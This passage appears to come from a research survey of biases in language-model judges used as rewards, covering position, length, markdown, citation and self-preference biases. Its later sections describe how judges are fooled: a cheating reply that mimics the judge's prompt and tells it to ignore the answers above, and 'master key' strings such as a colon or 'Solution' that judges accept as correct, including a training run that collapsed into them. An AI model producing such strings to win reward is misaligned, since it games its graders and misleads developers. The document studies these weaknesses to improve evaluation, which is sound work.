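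Tests on identical answers can understate position bias. All five of Soumik's judges scored within 0.04 of zero on such tests. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 12.5 points from an even split on MT-Bench, which is 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties. In Zhao and colleagues' *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, which studies the effect of citations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called all 1,200 comparisons between identical answers ties, but its verdicts varied with the order of the answers once one of them had citations. A judge can easily recognize two copies of the same text, so these tests are weak evidence about close decisions between different texts.

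Order matters most in close decisions, according to earlier work cited in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). Shaik and colleagues' results fit this. On JudgeBench pairs where swapping the order flipped the verdict, the judges' original verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs. Order seems to decide the comparisons that the judge can't decide from the content. GRPO probably produces many such comparisons because its answers are closely matched.

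The order in which possible scores are listed can bias a judge even when it reads only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight judges grade answers on five-point scales. They rearranged the list of score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 28% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five almost equally often.

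The order of the scores changed which answer ranked first on between 15% and 41% of prompts, so this bias doesn't simply cancel out in GRPO. Averaging over shuffled lists helps, and three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. The benefit depends on the judge. Shuffling raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B but by only 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B.

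For pairwise judges, the usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. To reduce that number, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, whether the verdict would flip if the order were reversed. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rates the flipping pair as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could therefore make the second call only for pairs the classifier rates as likely to flip. This requires access to the judge's weights, and Shaik and colleagues did not test how many calls it would save.

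### Length

A policy can always control the length of its answer, even when the software randomizes the order of the answers. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A correlation between length and verdict doesn't prove length bias, because a longer answer may cover more of the question, and an unbiased judge should then prefer it.

A near-zero correlation between length and verdict doesn't rule out length bias. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between answers with the verdict on MT-Bench and found values of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias was small, at least with their prompt. But two of those judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored padded answers when Soumik tested them directly, even though their correlations were only about 0.001. Ordinary long answers differ from short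 ones in many ways, some good and some bad, and the effects may cancel out.

A padding test makes an answer longer without making it better. Soumik used a model to expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. On the signed scale, where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, but with 50 pairs, Claude's score is a net difference of only six pairs. In 16 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the judges by actual length.

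In a companion test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time. This confirms that the judges can reward completeness, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%. The test is therefore informative only alongside the padded pairs, where the longer answer is not the better one.

Zhao and colleagues got a very different result with newer judges when they added text with no substance to one of two otherwise equivalent answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the unpadded answer in 99.5%, 99.8% and 92.2% of comparisons, respectively. The newer models may be better judges, but the kind of padding probably matters too. Text that is obviously empty is easy to penalize, while fluent elaboration can pass for thoroughness. The result is therefore good evidence that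 current judges reject crude padding, but weaker evidence that they reject polished padding.

Another method measures length bias on a benchmark with known correct verdicts, without specially written answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of images and text, takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second has a length bias of 0.20. This method controls for which answer is better but not for how easy the choice is, so some of the 0.20 could arise because the pairs in the first group are easier.

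AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, dealt with the problem statistically. Its length-controlled version, from 2024, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = q + \lambda d$$

where $q$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length and $\lambda$ is the strength of the link between length and verdict. Setting $d$ to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If $q$ is 0.1 and length contributes another 0.3, for example, the win rate falls from 60% to 52%.

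According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate with verbose answers and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. The same paper describes later research arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The regression can't separate useful information from padding, so the correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. The correction also applies to an average over many answers, whereas a reward has to be accurate for each one.

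None of the remedies Soumik tried consistently reduced length bias, and some increased it. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's length-bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Perhaps a judge that lists what each answer covers gives more credit to the answer with more to list.

### Markdown and citations

The largest biases in Soumik's study were toward markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. The judges compared 50 pairs of answers in both orders, with each pair presenting the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. Their bias scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

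Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily an error. To check, Soumik, the study's author, and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs, shown in random order. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o was close to the humans at 53%. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, especially when one is the study's author and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. But the Gemini models differed from the humans by 33 and 40 points, which is too much for these limitations alone to explain.

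The preference also varied by subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned toward prose, with a score of −0.45. The judges may therefore be applying a sensible rule, favoring markdown for technical answers, far too strictly.

A judge may also have good reason to prefer an answer with citations, because a real source makes the answer easier to check. Zhao and colleagues added source titles and citation blocks that only repeated evidence already in the answer, which removed most of that benefit. When told simply to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited version in 86% of comparisons on general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

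The researchers then added parts of the citation separately. Answers with only source titles added won 59% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 28% with Claude and 10% with DeepSeek. Adding only sentence numbers produced ties at least 95% of the time. When the researchers added an empty citation structure, GPT-5.5 chose the plain version in 48% of cases. The judges apparently respond more to a named source, which works as a claim of authority, than to brackets or numbers.

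Presentation bias can distort a ranking of whole systems. In a tournament among four ways of answering the same questions, GPT-5.5, acting as judge, scored the complete answers 98% with citations and 67% without them. When it saw only a summary of each answer's content, with the citations removed, both scored 83%.

A confident tone is harder to isolate because making an answer sound surer can also change its claim, as when "may cause bleeding" becomes "causes bleeding". Neither Soumik nor Zhao and colleagues tested tone.

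### What the remedies cost

Soumik compared several remedies on two benchmarks. The study came out in 2026, but the judges are models from 2024 and 2025. The first benchmark was a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, 24% of which people had called ties. The other was LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. The table gives the range of changes in agreement with the human labels across the five judges, in percentage points:

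| Remedy | Calls per comparison | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Scores on five criteria before the verdict | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 1 | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Criteria and reasoning, in both orders | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Swapping the order lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, but the drop overstates the harm. LLMBar's correct labels include no ties, so a tie always counts as an error. When a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so calling this a tie discards no consistent preference. On MT-Bench, some of the new ties match human ties, which helps explain the gains there. As a reward, a tie can count as half a win for each answer, which is also the average of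 two opposite verdicts. When only one verdict is a tie, averaging is better than Soumik's rule because it keeps a weak preference that the rule would discard.

Reasoning before the verdict was the only remedy that never reduced accuracy. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but it increased the preference for length.

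The combined remedy gave Claude the largest gain on MT-Bench, from 58.0% agreement to 69.5%. It also raised Claude's markdown score from +0.68 to +0.73 and its length score from −0.12 to +0.14. The result is probably a much better judge for ordinary evaluation. Used as a reward, however, it would favor markdown and length, which a policy can easily add to any answer, and a developer who looked only at agreement would miss this.

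Telling the judge to ignore presentation has a different cost. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the better-supported answer in 91 of the pairs. The researchers then tried five increasingly strict instructions and measured how often each judge chose that answer:

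| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

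Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. The last row is unsurprising, since its instruction practically requires a tie. The third and fourth rows are more worrying because they resemble instructions that developers use, and the fourth allows the judge to break ties by quality of support. Claude and DeepSeek still called more than a fifth of these pairs ties. In training, answers with complete evidence would then often receive no more reward than answers with a gap in their evidence.

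The first row shows that citations did not mislead the judges when there was a real difference in quality. But citations did mislead them on another 100 pairs, where the cited answer was only slightly vaguer and the annotators mostly saw a tie. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these pairs, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The one-sentence mild warning in the second row reduced all three figures to zero, with a loss of at most three points on the pairs with a real difference. The stricter wording mainly added ties.

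Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-step method that largely avoids this loss. One call turns both answers into records of their conclusions, evidence, reasoning and missing support, without the citations, and a second call compares the records. The three judges chose the better-supported answer 97% to 100% of the time. The test favors the method somewhat, because the first call must list missing support, which is the fault the researchers had introduced. The method costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Comparing every pair in a run the size of the *Autorubric* experiment would take 44,800 comparisons and cost roughly $830 to $970.

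## Preference for a model's own text

A judge may score its own text above other models' text because its own text is better. Self-preference is the part of the gap in scores that quality doesn't justify. It is harder to test for than position bias, because researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing them, but an answer from another model is a different answer. One possible cause of self-preference is self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from other text. A judge could also favor its own text without recognizing it, for instance because it gives higher scores to the style it writes in.

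### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions and then, as judge, compares each answer with a rival's. Its own answer is better on 70 questions. It picks its own answer on 63 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30, for a total of 78 wins. A weaker model writes the better answer on only 20 of 100 questions but picks its own on 35. The weaker model favors itself more, with 15 excess wins compared with the strong model's 8, although the strong model's higher win rate (78% compared with 35%) makes it look more biased.

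Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into two kinds of error:

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, $h$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $l$ is how often it picks the other answer when its own is better. For the strong model, this gives 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. Per 100 questions, the judge awarded itself 15 undeserved wins and denied itself 7 deserved ones, so the net figure leaves out much of the harm.

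Even $h$ can overstate self-preference, because some bad answers are hard to spot regardless of which model wrote them. If the strong model also picked a third model's bad answers 40% of the time on the same 30 questions, only 10 of the 50 percentage points in $h$ would be specific to the strong model's own text.

All these calculations require an independent way to tell which answer is better. For mathematics and code, a program can provide this. For open-ended answers, researchers use human labels or other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, uses the majority vote of three models that aren't being tested. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give answers from 20 models scores out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25, then measured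 how much more often each model picked its own answer from such a pair than general tastes would predict. More capable models were often no less biased. But the two scoring models' ratings of the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the pairs treated as equal probably weren't.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that self-preference is mostly deserved. Eleven open-weight judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. The models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. They also picked their own answers more often, and those choices were usually right. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's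 votes for its own answer were right.

However, when its own answer was wrong, the same model still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was seldom wrong. For example, a judge's own answer might be correct in 96 of 100 comparisons. If it picks its own answer in all 96, and in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its votes for itself are right. Its agreement rate would be high even though it missed 86% of its own mistakes.

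Precise grading criteria don't eliminate self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own programs by its average rate on programs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0, and two Claude models had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8. Since the bugs in good programs may be harder to find, they also grouped programs by how difficult they were to grade and compared programs within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

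The effect varied greatly with the task and the judge. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 ratios were clearly above 1. On HealthBench, where a panel of five judges served as the reference, GPT-5 overrated itself by almost 5 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 11, relative to how each judge rated models in general. But both Llama 4 models were less likely to overrate themselves than to overrate unrelated models. *UDA* (2025) also found that some judges scored their own answers lower than other judges did. The bias on HealthBench was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for topics such as emergency referrals. This is worrying because rubrics often use fault criteria to penalize dangerous advice.

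A judge may fail to notice an error in its own answer because it doesn't understand the problem, which is also why it made the error. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. They reran several earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the judge had no text of its own to prefer. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

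The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models and tasks. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but it had made only 20 errors to test. Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on multiple-choice questions but not at all on mathematics. The results were similar when the researchers used only responses from other models that reached the same wrong answer as the judge.

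This control matters more for a leaderboard than for a reward. A leaderboard needs a judge that treats all models alike, and Roytburg and colleagues give some reassurance about that. In training, a judge that accepts wrong answers because it can't solve the problem will reinforce them, whichever model wrote them. This is a particular risk when the policy judges its own answers, as at DeepSeek.

### Recognition or familiarity

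*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is a major source for the recognition explanation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers also tested for self-preference without human labels. If two unbiased models judge the same pairs of their summaries, the win rates they give themselves should add up to 100%, whichever model writes better. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models, but this would also happen if each model wrote in the style it rates highest.

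To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles, and the fine-tuned models that recognized their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, followed the same trend.

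This result is suggestive, but fine-tuning also made the models more decisive. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed. A judge that chooses mostly by order will score close to 50% on both recognition and preference, so making it more consistent could raise both scores without one causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their causal hypothesis.

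They also labeled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels can bias judges in either direction. These experiments show that judges can act on authorship when told who wrote a text, but not that they can work out the author for themselves. Developers can avoid the bias from labels by leaving the names out.

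When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, the evidence for recognition became even weaker. They used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for worse summaries from other models.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. Language models find text in their own style easier to predict, and they may give higher scores to text that is easy to predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

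$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model assigned the tokens a typical probability of one half, and a perplexity of 4 means one quarter.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from four families of open-weight models, each grading answers from all four families. No judge graded its own text, so any preference was for other models in its family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the possible wins and the other families an average of 46%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other three judges also favored Qwen answers, giving them 54% of the wins, which leaves a bias of about 8 points. The Yi judge had the same 8-point bias. It looked neutral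 because it gave Yi answers 50% of the wins, the same as it gave the rest, but the other judges gave Yi answers only 42%.

Measured this way, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. To check whether the answers from a judge's own family were better, Awuni and colleagues added the verdicts of two human annotators to their statistical model, for the comparisons on which the two agreed. The family effect didn't shrink. But the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons they labeled, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

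Answers from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with 4 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the bias, but some third feature could make text both easier to predict and more appealing, and they measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. In their rubric experiments, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was only weakly related to perplexity and more closely related to self-recognition and length. Changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality would help to settle the question, but Awuni and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

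The distinction between authorship and familiarity matters for training because all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model. A bonus for authorship alone would therefore largely cancel out, but a bonus for familiarity may not, because some answers can easily be more familiar to the judge than others.

### Judges and their students

If judges prefer a familiar style, they should also prefer models that learned that style from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

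The preference leakage score compares how two judges, $A$ and $B$, treat each other's students:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_{BB}-\bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

Here $w_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge $A$ gives its own student, and $\bar{w}_A$ is that student's average win rate across the two judges. The terms for $B$ work the same way. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, the score is 20%. Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a student's quality alone doesn't raise the score.

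With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage therefore depends heavily on the pair, and all the large scores involved Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score |
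|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the preference can persist through two rounds of training on another model's text. The students in those rows trained only on text from a model that had itself trained on the judge's text.

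The judges showed this preference even though they did about as well as guessing, or worse, when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. This is fairly strong evidence that a judge can favor a familiar way of writing without knowing where it came from.

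### Judges from other families

Choosing a judge from a different family than the policy is the obvious remedy, and it rules out the closest relationships. But the two models may still be more closely related than they appear, because developers often train on text from other companies' models and rarely disclose all of it. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

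Using a judge from a different model family than the policy can also reduce accuracy, because a weak judge may accept more of the policy's mistakes even if it doesn't favor the policy's style. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the diversity of their families did. Awuni and colleagues point out that panels also help less when their members make the same mistakes.

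The choice of judges on a panel can change many verdicts. Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates with a panel balanced across all four model families, and 18.5% of the verdicts differed. Family bias does not explain all of these differences. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58% of comparisons, but it also reversed its verdict on 79% of pairs when the order of the candidates changed, so most of its disagreement probably came from position bias.

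Other remedies keep the same judge. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Chen and colleagues found that having judges reason before giving a verdict helped, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results once they applied their control, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Using human labels as the standard, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favored its students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favored their opponents. A prompt intended to reduce the bias didn't narrow the gap, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3 points.

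A judge that starts out unrelated to the policy may become related to it, because training on the judge's verdicts teaches the policy to write the kind of answers the judge prefers. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on choices between pairs of answers. The judges made the choices, and other models wrote the answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, far below the 23.6% from copying the judges' text. But this was a single round of training on a fixed set of answers, and many rounds of reinforcement learning could produce more leakage.

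## Answers with no content that judges accept

Language-model judges accept some responses that contain no answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, with a program that returned the same text to every question. With GPT-4 as the judge, the program outscored the best verified models on three benchmarks. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, while the best verified model won 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified scores were 82.6 and 8.96.

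When GPT-4 was the judge, constant replies that merely claimed to be accurate, relevant and complete won less than 1% of comparisons. The reply that succeeded imitated the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above it, then a fake question that asked for no output, followed by two empty answers. GPT-4 apparently treated these as the real question and answers and, with two identical answers to choose from, picked the first, which carried the cheating program's label. This reply won 76.8% of comparisons on its own and 86.5% with a nonsensical prefix found by random search. The length correction helped the program because its reply was short.

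People designed this attack for a particular prompt template and refined it by querying GPT-4 many times. A policy in training is unlikely to find anything so elaborate, but it could easily produce a colon or a stock opening phrase.

### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying answers with no content after a training run collapsed into stock phrases that the judge rewarded. They tested ten such answers, which they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The other three are words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

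Each judge received a question, a master key as the response, and the correct answer. General-purpose judges were instructed to compare the response's final answer with the correct one and reply only YES or NO, with NO for anything unclear or incomplete. None of the ten master keys contains an answer, so every YES is a false positive. The 18,252 questions came from five datasets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems), AIME (competition problems), and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, which cover a wider range of subjects.

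In the table, the average covers all ten keys and weights the five datasets equally. The worst case is the highest rate for any one key on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
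| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |

To compute the kappas, five of the researchers graded 500 responses that Qwen2.5-7B had written to questions from the same datasets. They could use search engines but not language models, and their majority verdict served as the human label. Qwen2.5-72B's kappa against these labels was in the range conventionally called almost perfect, yet the model accepted two-thirds of the master keys.

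Both results can be true because the 500 responses were ordinary attempts at a problem, and even a few empty ones would hardly have changed the kappa. Suppose that half of 500 answers are correct, and the judge misgrades 15 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, for a kappa of 0.88. If six blank answers are added and the judge accepts four of them, the kappa falls only to 0.87.

Kappa can't be used even to rank judges by their resistance to master keys. Omni-Judge, a model fine-tuned to grade mathematics, and Llama-3-70B both had a kappa of 0.81, but their average false-positive rates were 14.3% for Omni-Judge and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

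The false-positive rate also varies widely by dataset and key. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted master keys on 0.7% of Multi-subject questions but 28.2% of AIME problems. o1 accepted them less often on harder problems, with a rate of 0.4% on AIME and 17.6% on GSM8K. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 17.9% of the time and "Solution" 90.9% of the time. For training, the worst case is probably more informative than the average, because a policy can exploit the judge with a single string that works.

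A filter that blocks the ten known keys would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences, phrases and words for text similar to the three English openers, and some of the matches worked about as well. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of problems. It accepted "Solution" on 40.1% and "Solution:" on 36.6%, but "The solution" on only 7.6%. This suggests that it would be hard to predict which variants work.

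*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a more aggressive attack that searches for strings among the judge's own likely outputs. These strings pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound. More realistic strings, added to the end of a response, produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

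### Larger judges and the self-solving hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. They tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but its kappa of 0.10 made it useless as a judge. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion model matched the 72-billion model's kappa of 0.88 with far fewer false positives, so Zhao and colleagues recommend medium-sized judges. That advice is based on one family of models, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B had similarly high false-positive rates of 76.9% and 80.6%.

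Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the rise among the largest models occurs because a capable judge may solve the question itself. If its answer is 12 and it sees that the reference is also 12, it may reply YES without checking whether the response contains a 12. They noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this.

They tested it in part by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge only the response and the reference answer. The average false-positive rates changed as follows:

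| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.2% | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The hypothesis predicts the drop in mathematics, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. But Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the master keys on NaturalReasoning when the question was left out, so some other mechanism must be involved. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but not for general reasoning, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

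### Reasoning and voting

Reasoning before the verdict improves judges on many ordinary comparisons, and voting can remove random errors. Zhao and colleagues combined the two. They had four judges reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. The table gives the average false-positive rate with a single immediate verdict, followed by the rate with reasoning and voting:

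| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% → 87.6% | 87.6% → 95.5% | 79.1% → 77.9% | 83.4% → 96.7% |
| MATH | 22.1% → 51.6% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 87.7% → 82.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% → 4.2% | 54.0% → 38.1% | 82.0% → 7.9% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% → 34.6% | 51.4% → 5.3% | 55.0% → 30.8% | 66.2% → 43.4% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% → 23.9% | 62.3% → 34.5% | 83.0% → 48.4% | 76.6% → 66.8% |

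The rate fell in 12 of the 20 cases and rose in the other eight. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose on every dataset, almost sevenfold on GSM8K. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so their separate effects are unknown. Voting alone would probably do little good, because it helps only when most verdicts are right. If a judge accepts a colon as an answer 70% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority vote of five verdicts accepts it 84% of the time.

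The results in mathematics give the self-solving hypothesis some further support. With reasoning, all four judges accepted master keys most often on GSM8K, the easiest of the three benchmarks, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME, the hardest. A judge that used its reasoning to solve the problem would usually reach the reference answer on an easy problem and reply YES, but would more often reach a different answer on a hard one and reply NO.

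The pattern is less consistent for judges tested without added reasoning. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5-72B follow the same order, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B reverse it. The Claude result is awkward for the hypothesis because Zhao and colleagues noticed the behavior in Claude.

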